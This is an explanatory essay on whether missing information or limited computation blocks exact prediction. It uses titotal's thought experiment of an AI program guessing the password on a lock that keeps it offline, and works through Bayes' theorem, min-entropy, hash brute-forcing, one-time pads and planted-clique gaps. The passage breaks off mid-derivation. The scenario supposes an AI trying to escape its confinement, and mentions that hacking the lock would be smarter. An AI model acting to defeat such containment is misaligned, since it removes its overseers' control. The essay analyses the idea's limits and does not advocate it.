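# Missing information and costly computation as barriers to exact prediction: the password-guessing example

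## The password question and the terms it needs

An exact prediction names the one outcome that will occur. An astronomer who gives the minute of an eclipse makes an exact prediction, but a weather service that gives a 70% chance of rain does not. Exact prediction faces two barriers. The information barrier arises when the predictor's evidence is compatible with several answers, so no amount of calculation can single one out and the predictor has to gather more evidence. The computation barrier arises when the evidence fixes the answer, but deriving it takes more steps than the predictor can carry out without a faster machine or a better method. Information theory provides measures of missing information, and computational complexity theory provides measures of the resources a calculation needs.

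In May 2023 the forum writer titotal, a computational physicist, posed a question that involves both obstacles. The essay, "Bandgaps, Brains, and Bioweapons", describes an employee of an AI company who spends a week chatting with the company's newest program. The employee has also set the password, at most ten characters long, on a lock that keeps the program off the internet. The program has only the chat log to work from, a month to compute, and one guess. Readers objected that a capable system would look for a bug in the lock instead, and titotal agreed that hacking would be smarter. The scenario excludes hacking because the question is only about what the program could infer.

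A correct guess would break no law of physics, because the number of possible passwords is finite. titotal puts that number at roughly 10^14 for letters and digits, which is too low. Ten characters drawn from lower-case letters and digits already allow 36^10 passwords, about 3.7 × 10^15, and adding capitals raises the figure to 62^10, about 8.4 × 10^17. The difference does not affect the argument. The program also doesn't have to guess at random. People choose passwords like "Visthebest1" (which, at eleven characters, is one too long here) far more often than "zbnw3n322", and collections of leaked passwords would help the program estimate how much more often. Signs in the chat that the employee is a native English speaker would change the estimate again. titotal still concludes that guessing the password is infeasible.

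The essay gives two reasons for this. The first is the amount of computation required. To learn from a remark, the program must calculate how likely the employee would be to type it under each possible password, which requires a model of the employee's brain. titotal deliberately simplifies the brain to 100 billion neurons, each either on or off, and lets only 1% of them differ from a known template. That still leaves 2 to the power of one billion possible states. The second reason is that the chat lacks relevant facts. A grumpy reply might come from a grumpy person, or from someone whose boss shouted that morning. If the program found a note indicating that the password is the name of the employee's first cat, which came to the family already named, it would still have to work out how a stranger named cats twenty years ago.

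titotal calls the whole task "incomputable", but these are separate complaints. A faster computer would help with simulating brains and would do nothing about the cat. Even the count of brain states is partly a count of missing facts, since the program would have to try so many brains only because it does not know which one it is talking to.

### Laplace's imagined intelligence

The idea of a predictor who faces neither barrier is much older. Laplace (1902), in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, the English translation of a French work of 1814, imagines an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the position of every thing, and is also "sufficiently vast to submit these data to analysis". Nothing would be uncertain to this intelligence, which later writers named Laplace's demon, and it would know the future as well as the past. It needs both complete facts and unlimited calculation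 to make such predictions.

Missing information can prevent exact prediction even when computing power is not a limit. *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) describes a character called the Senior Apprentice, who calculates as fast as the demon and knows the true law by which a system changes, but can observe its starting state only within a margin of error. In a system where small differences grow, she cannot predict the exact state it will reach, though she can still give sound probabilities for it. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) applies the same point to a machine with arbitrarily large computing power, because its measuring instruments would still have finite precision.

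Frigg and colleagues treat ignorance of the law as a separate handicap from ignorance of the starting state, and *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026), a blog post, likewise divides the demon's resources into laws, data and compute. Laws and data both count as information when the question is whether missing information or insufficient computation prevents exact prediction. If someone cannot tell which of two laws holds, their evidence is compatible with two futures, and faster computation would not reveal which one will occur.

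Even when the facts are known, an exact prediction may require a lot of calculation. Laplace's example is the comet that Edmond Halley identified with the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682, and expected to return around the start of 1759. Astronomers had the law of gravity and the record of past sightings, but to get a closer date, Alexis Clairaut had to work out the pull of Jupiter and Saturn. After "immense calculations", he put the comet's closest approach to the Sun near the beginning of April 1759, and it came in March. Clairaut improved the forecast mainly by doing arithmetic on facts that astronomers already had. In a passage that Aaronson (2011) uses as an epigraph in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Alan Turing calls it a fallacy to assume that a mind presented with a fact sees all its consequences at once, and says that philosophers and mathematicians are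 especially prone to this mistake.

Laplace did not expect anyone to acquire the demon's powers, and *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* even calls the demon a straw man. Later in his essay, Laplace remarks that a molecule of air follows a path as regular as a planet's, and that the only difference is our ignorance. The essay is about how to use probability to reason despite that ignorance.

### Probabilities, evidence and bits

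An example from Laplace illustrates most of the terms needed here. There are three urns, A, B and C. One holds only black balls and the other two hold only white ones. Someone is about to draw a ball from C. An observer who knows only this has no reason to favour any urn as the black one, and so gives each a probability of one third. These probabilities form a probability distribution, which is a list of the possible outcomes with a probability for each, adding up to one. If the observer then learns that A holds white balls, the probabilities become zero for A and one half each for B and C. If the observer learns that B holds white balls too, they become certain that the ball from C will be black, although the contents of C have not changed. The probabilities before taking a piece of evidence into account are the prior, and those afterwards are the posterior.

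Most evidence does not eliminate candidates so cleanly. The general rule is Bayes' theorem, which multiplies each candidate's prior probability by the probability of the evidence if that candidate were the true one, then rescales the results to add up to one. titotal imagines the program announcing its commitment to all sentient creatures "with flesh", and the employee answering that this is a creepy way to phrase it. If the employee would be twice as likely to type that answer with password A as with password B, the odds of A against B double. If the answer is equally likely either way, the odds do not change, even if the program learns something about the employee's sense of humour.

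Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, gave uncertainty a unit. The entropy of a distribution, in bits, is

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes and p is the probability of each. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The observer of the urns starts with log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, drops to one bit on learning that A is white, and ends at zero. A password of exactly ten characters that a machine picks at random from 62 letters and digits has an entropy of about 59.5 bits, and each bit that a guesser learns about it halves the number of candidates. People who make up their own passwords start well below that, because they favour words and names. Entropy is an average over all the outcomes, though, and the program gets a single guess; its best chance of success depends on a related quantity, min-entropy, which looks only at the likeliest candidate.

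### What a calculation costs

A computer can check a password by storing a hash instead of the password itself. A hash is a fixed-length scrambled value that is easy to compute from a password and hard to reverse. When a user logs in, the system hashes what the user typed and compares the result with the stored value. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current password standard of NIST, the US standards institute. According to *NIST password guidelines*, a summary by the software vendor Netwrix, the standard requires organisations to hash each password with a salt (a random string that differs from user to user), using methods that make guessing passwords from a stolen file take a lot of computation.

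If the program has the hash and the salt but no chat log, the barrier to finding the employee's password is the length of the search. Almost certainly only one password of ten characters or fewer produces that hash, so the evidence determines the answer, and a program with unlimited time could hash every candidate until one matched. With the chat log alone, the program could finish every relevant calculation and still be unable to rule out many passwords.

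How fast such a search grows with the size of the problem matters more than how long it takes on a particular machine. Complexity theorists call a method efficient if its number of steps grows polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n². Exponential growth, such as 2^n, multiplies the number of steps by a fixed factor each time n rises by one. At n = 10, n² is 100 and 2^n is 1,024, but at n = 60, n² is 3,600 and 2^n is more than 10^18. Aaronson compares the gap to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. Each extra character in a password of letters and digits multiplies the number of candidates by 62, while checking each candidate takes about the same work as before.

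The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* illustrates the contrast with two methods. Euclid's method for finding out whether two numbers share a factor takes at most five divisions per decimal digit, so at most 2,000 for numbers of 400 digits. Trial division, which looks for a number's factors by testing every smaller number, would take roughly 10^400. Mathematicians know better ways to factor, but the example shows that a method that works well on small cases can be impractical even for a problem that fits on a few lines of paper. The polynomial rule is only a rule of thumb. Aaronson concedes that a method taking 1.00000001^n steps would in practice be much faster than one taking n^10000.

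An algorithm could solve an intractable problem in principle, but only with more time or memory than any realistic computer has. An uncomputable problem is one that no algorithm solves in all cases, however long it runs. Aaronson's history of mathematical logic has an example of each. In the 1920s, David Hilbert hoped for a mechanical procedure that would decide the truth of any mathematical statement. In the 1930s, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that even sorting all statements into those provable, disprovable or undecided in a given formal system is uncomputable. A computer could determine whether a statement has a proof of at most 1,000 binary symbols by checking all 2^1000 strings, but the universe would decay into black holes and radiation long before it finished. The P versus NP problem, which remains open, is in essence whether some cleverer method can always avoid such a search.

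According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Alan Cobham argued in 1965 that the difficulty of computing a function is as much a property of the function as uncomputability is. On that view, the difficulty doesn't depend only on the computers of the day. titotal's main physical example, the exact calculation of a crystal's band gap (a range of energies its electrons cannot have), may be intractable in this sense. Finding a password from its hash is computable, since the list of candidates is finite. Finding one from a chat log may not be a computational problem at all. If two employees with different passwords could produce the same log, there is no function from logs to passwords for an algorithm to compute.

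### Exact answers and good probabilities

A predictor that cannot name the outcome may still have a good deal of information about it. The usual minimum standard for probabilities is calibration, which Philip Dawid's 1982 paper *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* explains with a rain forecaster. The forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and the same match holds for every other probability the forecaster uses.

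Calibration by itself is easy to achieve. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is calibrated but never distinguishes wet days from dry ones. Likewise, a program that faces randomly generated passwords and gives every candidate the same minute probability is perfectly calibrated but will almost never guess the right one. A better-informed predictor gives sharper probabilities that are still calibrated. Suppose the program reads the chat logs of many employees and gives its top candidate for each employee's password a one-in-a-thousand chance. If it is right for about one employee in a thousand, it has made no error of reasoning and has done enormously better than a blind guess, but it has still failed at titotal's task 999 times out of 1,000.

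It is better to ask how likely the program is to guess the password than whether it can. A guesser that picks the most likely candidate always has some chance of being right, at worst one divided by the number of candidates, and on average evidence never lowers that chance. titotal's "no" amounts to a judgement that the chance is still small after a week of chat.

Anyone who wants to check that judgement, or to diagnose another failed prediction, can save effort by taking the questions in order. The first is what would still be unknown with unlimited computation. If several answers would still be possible, no amount of computation can make the prediction exact, and the next question is how far the available evidence narrows them down. If only one answer would be possible, the next question is how much computation the best known method needs to find it. If it needs too much, the next step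 is to look for shortcuts, though some processes have none (Stephen Wolfram calls these computationally irreducible). Planning comes last, because a planner has to know whether information or computation is lacking before deciding whether to buy computing time, learn another fact, or act on the probabilities already known.

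## The first test: what unlimited computation would leave unknown

The first test of what prevents an exact prediction is to imagine a predictor with unlimited computation. It could use all the evidence to calculate the exact posterior probability of every possible answer. Missing information would account for any uncertainty that remained, and limited computation for the rest of the original uncertainty.

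An example of titotal's from materials physics shows that whether information is missing can depend on how the question is worded. If someone asks for the band gap of a perfect silicon crystal, they have supplied every fact the equations need, and any difficulty lies in solving them. But if they ask for the band gap of a particular lump of silicon, they have not said what impurities it contains or how warm it is. The lump could be any of many slightly different materials, so even an exact solution for pure silicon would not answer the question.

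Anyone who applies the test must therefore state the evidence first, including background knowledge such as statistics on how often people choose each password.

For most purposes, the test should treat a posterior of 99.9999% as certainty, because evidence rarely proves that only one answer is logically possible. Both barriers can also be present at once, when the evidence leaves a few possible answers and even those take too long to compute.

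### The best possible first guess

Suppose there are N possible passwords and, given the evidence, password x has probability p(x). A guesser can name one password outright or pick at random, choosing x with probability q(x). The choice may depend on the evidence in any way at all, but the guesser has no other access to the password. The chance of a correct guess is then the sum of q(x)p(x) over all the passwords. Call the largest of the probabilities p_max. No p(x) exceeds it, and the q(x) add up to one, so

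Σ q(x) p(x) ≤ p_max Σ q(x) = p_max.

The guesser reaches this ceiling by always guessing the most likely password. The proof doesn't depend on how the guesser arrived at q, so the ceiling holds however long the guesser computes, and even for a strategy that no algorithm could carry out.

Dodis, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2008), in *Fuzzy Extractors*, a paper on making cryptographic keys out of passwords and fingerprints, call p_max the predictability of the secret. Min-entropy expresses the same number in bits:

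H_min = −log₂ p_max, so that p_max = 2^(−H_min).

With a min-entropy of 10 bits, the best first guess succeeds once in 1,024 attempts, and each further bit halves the chance.

For a random password of ten letters and digits, the min-entropy and the entropy are both 59.5 bits, and the ceiling is one in 8.4 × 10^17. Also allowing shorter passwords would add less than 2% to the number of candidates. titotal's lower count of about 10^14 fits 26^10, the number of strings of ten lowercase letters.

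titotal also describes one in N as the worst the program could do. It is the worst for a guesser who picks uniformly at random. Such a guesser succeeds with probability Σ (1/N) p(x) = 1/N, however the employee chose the password, because the p(x) add up to one. A program that trusts a bad model of people can do worse, for example by confidently naming a password that no one uses. But the uniform guess is always available, so no program has to accept a lower chance than 1/N.

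How far the ceiling rises above 1/N depends on how unevenly people choose passwords and how much the guesser knows about the pattern. If half of all employees share one password but the guesser has no idea which, the guesser's own p_max is far below one half.

### Why entropy gives the wrong odds

Shannon entropy, the seemingly natural measure of how hard a password is to guess, can be wrong by a factor of a billion. Suppose that half of people use a single password that every guesser knows about, and the other half choose uniformly among 2^60 others. Not knowing which half a person belongs to contributes one bit of entropy. The choice among 2^60 passwords contributes 60 bits half the time, or 30 bits on average, for a total of 31 bits. With a uniform choice among 2^31 passwords, which also has 31 bits of entropy, the first guess would succeed about once in two billion attempts, but here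 it succeeds half the time. The min-entropy is one bit, which correctly gives a one-half chance of success on the first guess.

Entropy averages surprise over all outcomes, so many improbable passwords can raise it without making the most popular one any less likely. Min-entropy is never larger than entropy, and the two are equal when all possible passwords are equally likely.

A guesser with unlimited attempts might still hope that entropy measures the work involved. Massey (1994), in *Guessing and Entropy*, studied the average number of guesses that a person needs when trying the possibilities in order from likeliest to least likely. Massey proved that this average is at least

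¼ · 2^H + 1

whenever the entropy H is 2 bits or more. For the 31-bit example the bound comes to about 540 million guesses. The true average is about 2^58, or 3 × 10^17, because the unlucky half of the searches run through an enormous list.

Massey also proved that entropy gives no useful upper bound on the average number of guesses. In one example, a value has probability 99.8% and 999,999 others share the remaining 0.2% equally. The entropy is only about 0.06 bits, yet the average number of guesses is 1,001. Nearly every search ends at the first guess, but the rare exceptions take so many guesses that they dominate the average. Someone defending an account against repeated attacks may care about that average, but it is irrelevant to a program that gets only one guess.

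### What a clue can add

A clue with M possible values can raise the program's average chance of a correct first guess at most M-fold, however the program uses it. M is 2 for a yes-or-no answer and 62 for the first character of a password of letters and digits.

To see why, compare the informed guesser with one who never receives the clue and makes one up by rolling a fair M-sided die. The invented clue matches the real one with probability 1/M, and when it does, the guesser does as well as if the clue had been genuine. A guesser without the clue can therefore achieve at least 1/M of the informed guesser's success rate. No uninformed strategy beats p_max, so the informed rate is at most M × p_max. Dodis and colleagues state the result in bits. A clue with 2^λ possible values lowers the min-entropy by at most λ bits, if one averages the chance of success over the clue's values before taking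 the logarithm.

Learning the first character of a uniformly random password reaches the limit exactly, since it cuts the candidates from 62^10 to 62^9. Asking "Is the password Kq7mZ2xT9b?" also reaches the limit, even though the answer is nearly always no. A yes contributes 1/N to the average chance of success and a no contributes another 1/N, so the average chance doubles from 1/N to 2/N. Twenty yes-or-no answers can raise the chance by a factor of 2^20, about a million, which still leaves it at no more than one in 8 × 10^11. A guesser would need at least 60 such answers to be certain of a random ten-character password.

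These are averages, and a lucky guesser can do better. A yes to the question about Kq7mZ2xT9b, for example, would reveal the password. Dodis and colleagues also show that, after the twenty answers, there is at most a one in 1,024 probability that the guesser's chance of being right on the first guess is more than 1,024 times the average. Even 1,024 times the average is only about one in 800 million.

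The order of averaging and taking logarithms matters. In one of their examples, a secret and a clue are each 1,000 bits long. Half the time the clue is an exact copy of the secret, and otherwise the two are unrelated. The guesser can tell which case applies from the clue's first bit. A guesser who always repeats the clue is right slightly more than half the time. But the secret's min-entropy is 0 bits in the first case and 1,000 in the second, and averaging those figures gives 500, which wrongly suggests that the secret is extremely safe.

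The M-fold bound is useful when a clue is short, for instance when a system reveals only whether a login succeeded. It puts no useful limit on what a week of chat can reveal, because there are far more possible chat logs than passwords. In that case, the program can improve its guess only to the extent that the employee's words depend on the password.

### One password, with and without its hash

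Suppose now that a machine picked the employee's ten characters uniformly at random, that the program has this fact as input, and that the employee never alludes to the password in conversation. If the program otherwise has only the chat log, its best first guess has one chance in 8.4 × 10^17 of being right. Unlimited computation would not improve those odds, so the barrier is missing information.

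Suppose the program next obtains a 256-bit hash of the password, along with the salt. A good hash behaves roughly as if it gave each password a random value, so each wrong password has one chance in 2^256 of matching. There are about 2^59.5 wrong passwords, so the expected number of false matches is about 2^−196.5, or 7 × 10^−60. A program with unlimited computation would therefore almost certainly open the lock on its first attempt, so the barrier is now computation.

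The hash also lets the program test any number of passwords against the stolen value and use the lock's one permitted guess only after finding a match. At an assumed 10^10 tries a second, a full search of 62^10 candidates takes about 2.7 years, though on average the program finds the match halfway through. If the company used a deliberately slow hash that limited the same attacker to 10^4 tries a second, the full search would take 2.7 million years.

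Slowing the hash by a factor of a million increases the attacker's work about as much as adding three or four random characters to the password, but it adds no uncertainty for someone with unlimited time. Dodis and colleagues note that the salt adds none either. They also point out that the standard definition of a function that is hard to reverse assumes a uniformly random input. It does not guarantee the same difficulty for passwords that people make up, which an attacker can try in order of popularity.

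Shannon's entropy does not measure any of this protection. Once the program has the hash, the entropy of the password is practically zero, whether the program can make 10^10 guesses a second or only 10^4. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) attribute this kind of mismatch to assuming that the observer has unlimited computing power, and they use a time-bounded entropy for observers whose computing power is limited.

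A shorter hash of 50 bits would leave both barriers in place. About 745 wrong passwords would match it along with the right one. All the matches would be equally likely, so unlimited computation could not raise the chance of a correct first guess above about one in 745. At 10^4 tries a second, the program would need roughly 3,600 years to find even one match.

Finally, suppose the program has no hash but intercepts the encrypted password. The employee has used a one-time pad, a list of secret random numbers as long as the message, which the sender and receiver use once and then destroy. The employee numbers the 62 characters from 0 to 61, adds a pad number to the number of each character in the password, and subtracts 62 if the total exceeds 61.

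Suppose a four-digit PIN is encrypted with a pad and the intercepted text is 7302. If the PIN was 1234, the pad must have been 6178. If the PIN was 9999, the pad must have been 8413. Every PIN has exactly one pad that would have produced 7302, and all pads are equally likely, so every PIN makes the intercepted text equally probable. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior therefore equals the prior. The same holds for the ten-character password. Its encrypted form is a string of ten characters on the program's screen, just as a hash is a string of digits. With unlimited computation, the program could recover the password from the hash, but it could learn nothing about the password from the encrypted text.

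The 30-day column in the table below uses titotal's limit of about a month.

| Evidence about the random password | Best first-guess chance, unlimited computation | Chance after 30 days of computing |
|---|---|---|
| Chat log only | 1 in 8.4 × 10^17 | the same |
| 256-bit hash, 10^10 tries a second | almost 1 | about 3% |
| 256-bit hash, 10^4 tries a second | almost 1 | about 3 in 100 million |
| Text encrypted with a one-time pad | 1 in 8.4 × 10^17 | the same |

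A one-time pad preserves existing uncertainty about a password but adds none. If half the employees use the same known password, the program can ignore the intercepted text, guess that password, and be right half the time.

### Shannon's enemy with unlimited time

Cryptographers have used this test since the 1940s. Shannon's 1949 paper *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, which began as a confidential report in 1946, treats "theoretical secrecy" and "practical secrecy" separately. The theoretical part covers how safe a cipher is against an enemy with "unlimited time and manpower". The practical part compares how much labour it takes to solve ciphers that such an enemy could certainly solve.

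Shannon calls a cipher perfectly secret if intercepting the encrypted text leaves the enemy's probabilities for the possible messages unchanged. The one-time pad has this property. Perfect secrecy requires at least as many keys as possible messages. If no key could turn a certain message into the intercepted text, the enemy could rule that message out, and its probability would change. So every possible message needs a key that turns it into that text. These keys must all be different, because the receiver must be able to recover a single message from the key and the text. To hide a random ten-character password perfectly, the employee therefore needs a pad with at least 62^10 possible values, which is as hard to store and deliver safely as the password itself.

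Most ciphers use a short key for long messages, so each intercepted letter gives the enemy more information. In simple substitution, the cipher of newspaper puzzles, the key is a rearrangement of the alphabet that replaces each letter with another throughout the message. There are 26! keys, about 4 × 10^26, or 88.4 bits. According to Shannon, an enemy who intercepts 15 letters will usually find many messages of comparable probability, but with 50 letters, one message usually has a probability near one.

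Shannon calls the approximate length at which the solution becomes unique the unicity distance. It depends on the redundancy of the language, meaning how far its rules and habits restrict which strings of letters can occur. If all strings of English letters were equally likely, each letter would carry log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits. A common estimate for actual English is about 1.5 bits, which leaves a redundancy D of 3.2 bits per letter. A random string of n letters then reads as English with a probability of about 2^(−Dn). An enemy who tries all 2^H(K) keys, where H(K) is the size of the key in bits, can expect about

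2^(H(K) − Dn)

wrong keys to give readable text. That number falls to one when n = H(K)/D, which for simple substitution is 88.4/3.2, or about 28 letters.

Shannon's own figure is about 30 letters. He works in decimal digits, puts the redundancy at 0.7 digits per letter (2.3 bits) and mistakenly gives the logarithm of 26! as about 20, when it is 26.6. With the same redundancy, the correct logarithm would give 38 letters. All three figures lie between the 15 letters that are too few and the 50 that are usually enough.

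Each bit of a hash eliminates about half of the remaining wrong passwords, just as each letter of encrypted text eliminates most of the remaining wrong keys. The hash of a random 59.5-bit password must be about 60 bits long before it is likely to match only one password, so a 50-bit hash is too short and a 256-bit hash is far longer than necessary.

More evidence doesn't always lead to a unique answer. Shannon describes "ideal" systems, in which the enemy still faces many reasonable solutions no matter how much text they intercept. Such systems are possible for some languages with a key of fixed size, though Shannon found them complex and sensitive to transmission errors.

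All of this assumes that the enemy knows the right prior probabilities, which Shannon admits can be a problem. For a message between Martian invaders, the priors would be too uncertain to mean anything. In ordinary code-breaking, Shannon argues, only extreme errors in the priors matter much, because the number of possible messages grows exponentially and the measures are logarithmic. Smaller errors matter more when guessing a password from a chat log. An analyst who thinks the most likely password has a probability of 1% when it really has 0.01% will overstate the chance of success a hundredfold.

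Once an attacker has intercepted enough text to determine the key, the number of possible keys is a poor guide to how much work it takes to find the right one. Trying all 26! keys of a simple substitution cipher at 10^10 a second would take over a billion years, but people solve these ciphers with pencil and paper by looking for common letters and short words. Two ciphers with the same number of keys can have the same unicity distance (the amount of text needed to determine the key) and still differ enormously in how long they take to break.

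### Statistical-computational gaps

Statisticians have found the same division in problems where no one is trying to hide anything. *Multiple Planted Structures Below √n* (2026) describes a statistical-computational gap as a range of signal strengths in which detection is possible in principle but the known polynomial-time algorithms fail. The standard example is the planted clique problem.

Suppose we toss a coin for each pair of n people to decide whether they know each other. We then choose k of them at random and introduce them all to one another, so that they form a clique, a group in which everyone knows everyone else. An observer sees the full list of who knows whom and has to find the planted clique. In *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, a survey of such problems, Wein (2025) stresses that the clique's location must be random, because if it were fixed, a trivial program with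 the answer written into it would solve the problem. Similarly, for any one employee there is a program that prints the right password, but no one can pick out that program without the evidence.

Cliques also arise by chance, and the largest of these has about 2 log₂ n members. If the planted clique is smaller than that, no procedure can reliably detect it among the natural ones. If it is somewhat larger, an exhaustive search will find it. These thresholds are exact only as n grows without limit, but they are a fair guide for a million people, where 2 log₂ n is about 40. In a purely random network of that size, the expected number of 40-person cliques is about 2^−142. Cliques that swap one planted member for an outsider are more likely, but their expected number is still only 0.00007. The list of acquaintances therefore almost certainly determines who the 40 people are. Checking a proposed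 group takes only 780 look-ups, but there are about 10^192 groups of 40 to check.

Some methods are faster than checking every group, but Wein gives the running time of exhaustive search as n^O(log n), which grows faster than any polynomial. The known polynomial-time algorithms need a clique of order √n, which is 1,000 in a group of a million. If the clique has between about 40 and roughly 1,000 members, the data determine the answer but no known fast method finds it, though no one has proved that a fast method is impossible.

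The simplest fast method sorts people by their number of acquaintances, and it shows where √n comes from. In a group of a million, each person knows about 500,000 others, and chance makes that number vary by around 500 in either direction. A member of a planted clique of k people gains about k/2 acquaintances. If k is 40, the extra 20 are too few to detect against the random variation. If k is several thousand, the members have unusually many acquaintances, and the observer can find them at the top of the sorted list.

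Other methods use more of the data. In *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, Kunisky and Mao (2026) score each pair of people +1 if they know each other and −1 if they don't, multiply the scores along small patterns of connections, and add up the products. In a random network the positive and negative products tend to cancel, but inside a clique every product is +1. They estimate these sums efficiently, which lets them find cliques of about 0.33√n members in roughly the time it takes to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers. An earlier method that runs in close to n² steps needed 0.61√n. For a million people, the required clique size falls from about 607 members to 332.

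An observer can also find smaller cliques by computing for longer. One technique, from 1998, starts by guessing a few members of the clique and then looks only at the people who know all of them. Each correct guess removes about half of the crowd and almost none of the clique, so the clique becomes easier to see. The observer has to repeat this for a great many wrong guesses. For a clique of 0.076√n people, or 76 in a million, the best bound that Kunisky and Mao report is about n^4.2 steps. This is polynomial, but it comes to roughly 10^25 steps when n is a million. For any fixed polynomial running time, the smallest clique that these methods find still grows in proportion to √n, while the data are enough to determine cliques whose size grows only with log n.

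Splitting the hidden structure into several cliques does not seem to close the gap. *Multiple Planted Structures Below √n* gives lower bounds for two broad families of algorithms, and the combined size of the cliques plays the same role in these bounds as the size of a single clique.

Some problems of this kind have no gap. *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems* (2026) analyses a variant in which each pair of m people has a noisy measurement instead of a yes or no, and pairs inside the hidden group of k have measurements that average μ higher. One test scans every possible group of k for a high total and succeeds when μ is well above √(log m / k). A faster test averages all the measurements and succeeds when μ is well above m/k². For small groups, the slow scan can detect much weaker signals. Once k passes about m^(2/3), or 10,000 people in a million,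 the average does as well as any test could, so the gap disappears and a limit on computing power makes almost no difference to the observer.

The planted clique is an artificial puzzle. Wein says it became popular largely because of its links to other problems, and regards sparse principal component analysis as closer to real data. In that problem, an analyst has measurements of many variables and looks for a small set that varies together, as a biologist might look for a few related genes among thousands. With 10,000 variables, a comparable number of samples and 100 relevant variables, the thresholds in Wein's survey, ignoring constant factors, put the weakest recoverable signal at a strength of about 0.1, while the known fast algorithms need about 1. Between those strengths, an analyst whose software finds nothing may already have enough data to recover the signal, and collecting more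 samples is one way to compensate for limited computing power.

*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the field, contrasts these average-case results with traditional ones, which concern the worst possible input. Even if a problem is hard in the worst case, the hard inputs may never come up in practice. The planted clique conjecture concerns typical random networks, so someone who generates one at random can expect it to be hard.

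Public-key encryption lets anyone encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of a secret key can read it. Unlike the one-time pad, it relies entirely on the computation barrier, because an attacker with unlimited time could break any reliable public-key scheme by trying every possible secret key until one fits the published key. In *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography*, Ghosal, Hair and colleagues (2026) build a public-key scheme and prove it secure against attackers with polynomial resources if two conjectures hold: a version of the planted clique conjecture, and another about solving noisy systems of equations.

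## What a week of conversation reveals about a password

A message helps the program guess the password only if some passwords would make the employee more likely to type that message than others would. How much a week of chat helps therefore depends on how closely the employee's words are related to the password.

### Updating on one message at a time

In an invented case, there is a 60% chance that the employee's password is one of 10,000 equally likely combinations of 100 familiar words and 100 two-digit endings, and a 40% chance that a machine picked it at random. Each combination then has a probability of 0.6/10,000, and each random string is far less likely, so the best first guess succeeds 0.006% of the time.

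On Monday the employee mentions Saturday's football match. Suppose that ten of the 100 words are names of teams, that 30% of people with a team in their password would make such a remark, and that 10% of everyone else would. Bayes' theorem then gives these posteriors:

| Kind of password | Prior | Chance of the remark | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team name and digits | 6% | 30% | 1.8% | 16.1% |
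| Other word and digits | 54% | 10% | 5.4% | 48.2% |
| Random string | 40% | 10% | 4.0% | 35.7% |

The probability rises from 0.006% to 0.016% for each of the 1,000 team passwords and falls to 0.0054% for each password with another pattern. On Tuesday the employee complains about the rain. People do this regardless of their passwords, so the probabilities don't change.

On Wednesday the employee brings up football again. The program should not triple the odds a second time, because someone who talks about football on Monday will probably do so on Wednesday too, whatever the password is. It has to calculate how likely the second remark is given the first, and that probability may be nearly the same for all three rows of the table. A week of messages can therefore reveal much less about the password than a reader would expect from the number of messages.

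Suppose that by Friday the chat has left only five possible words and ten possible endings, or 50 patterns. If the chance that the password follows one of these patterns is still 60%, the best first guess now succeeds 1.2% of the time (0.6/50), 200 times as often as before. With 50 guesses, the program would succeed 60% of the time. Further guesses would almost never succeed, because only the random strings would be left.

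The chat can also lower the program's chance of guessing the password, though not on average. If the employee mentions using a password manager, and this raises the probability that the password is a random string from 40% to 90%, the chance that the best first guess is right drops from 1.2% to 0.2%.

### Whether the program has to simulate brains

titotal's objection to this procedure is that the program cannot fill in the third column without a model of the employee's brain, and even the essay's simplified model allows 2^billion brains.

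If the program could run all 2^billion possible brains, it would discard those that would have typed something else and add up the remaining probability for each password. The result would be the exact posterior. It would usually still cover many passwords, because people with different passwords can type the same things. At 1.5 bits per letter, the common estimate for English, 300,000 characters from the employee carry about 450,000 bits. Picking out one brain from 2^billion takes a billion bits, so more than 999 million bits would still be missing.

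The number of possible brains is a poor guide to how hard the password is to guess, because the password accounts for at most about 60 of those billion bits. If the employee typed it into the chat, the program would have the password but almost no other information about the brain.

The program can also estimate the chances without simulating anyone. It only needs a figure for how much more often people with one kind of password talk about football than people with another kind, which it could get by counting if it had records of enough people. Car insurers likewise charge teenagers more without simulating them. titotal accepts that approximate models of people are useful, and expects an AI to make good guesses about someone's native language, age, gender, race and education from a week of chat, with rapidly diminishing returns after that.

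The amount of computation that simulation requires therefore only keeps us from learning what the approximations miss. The employee's wording could contain faint regularities that depend on the password and that only a detailed brain model would reveal. The essay gives no example of one.

The missing inputs are a more serious problem, whether or not brains amplify tiny differences as chaotic systems do. Besides the boss's shouting, titotal mentions rain and a night disturbed by a car alarm as possible influences on a reply. Suppose that on a quiet day a grumpy person snaps at the program 40% of the time and an easygoing person 10% of the time. A sharp reply then favours "grumpy" by four to one. Now suppose half of all days include a quarrel at work, after which both types snap 50% of the time. If the program has no record of the quarrels, it has to average over both kinds of day. The grumpy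 person snaps 45% of the time overall and the easygoing one 30%, so the same reply favours "grumpy" by only 1.5 to one.

Learning about the quarrel would fix this, but a perfect copy of the employee's brain would not, because the program would not know what inputs to give it. Temperament is also only indirect evidence about the password, so the 1.5 to one ratio shrinks again unless grumpy people choose very different passwords from everyone else.

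### The name of the first cat

titotal presents the note saying that the password is the name of the employee's first cat as an easier version of the task. This version really is much easier, and the note does nearly all of the work. It replaces nearly 10^18 candidates with a list of cat names. If the commonest name belonged to 1% of cats at the time (another invented figure), the program could guess that name and be right 1% of the time without reading any of the chat.

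The chat can add very little to this. A stranger chose the name, so the employee's character had no influence on it. Leave aside for the moment the possibility that the employee mentions the cat, and suppose that the chat is equally likely whatever the cat was called. Let x be the name, y the chat, and z anything that the program works out from the chat, such as a personality profile. Then

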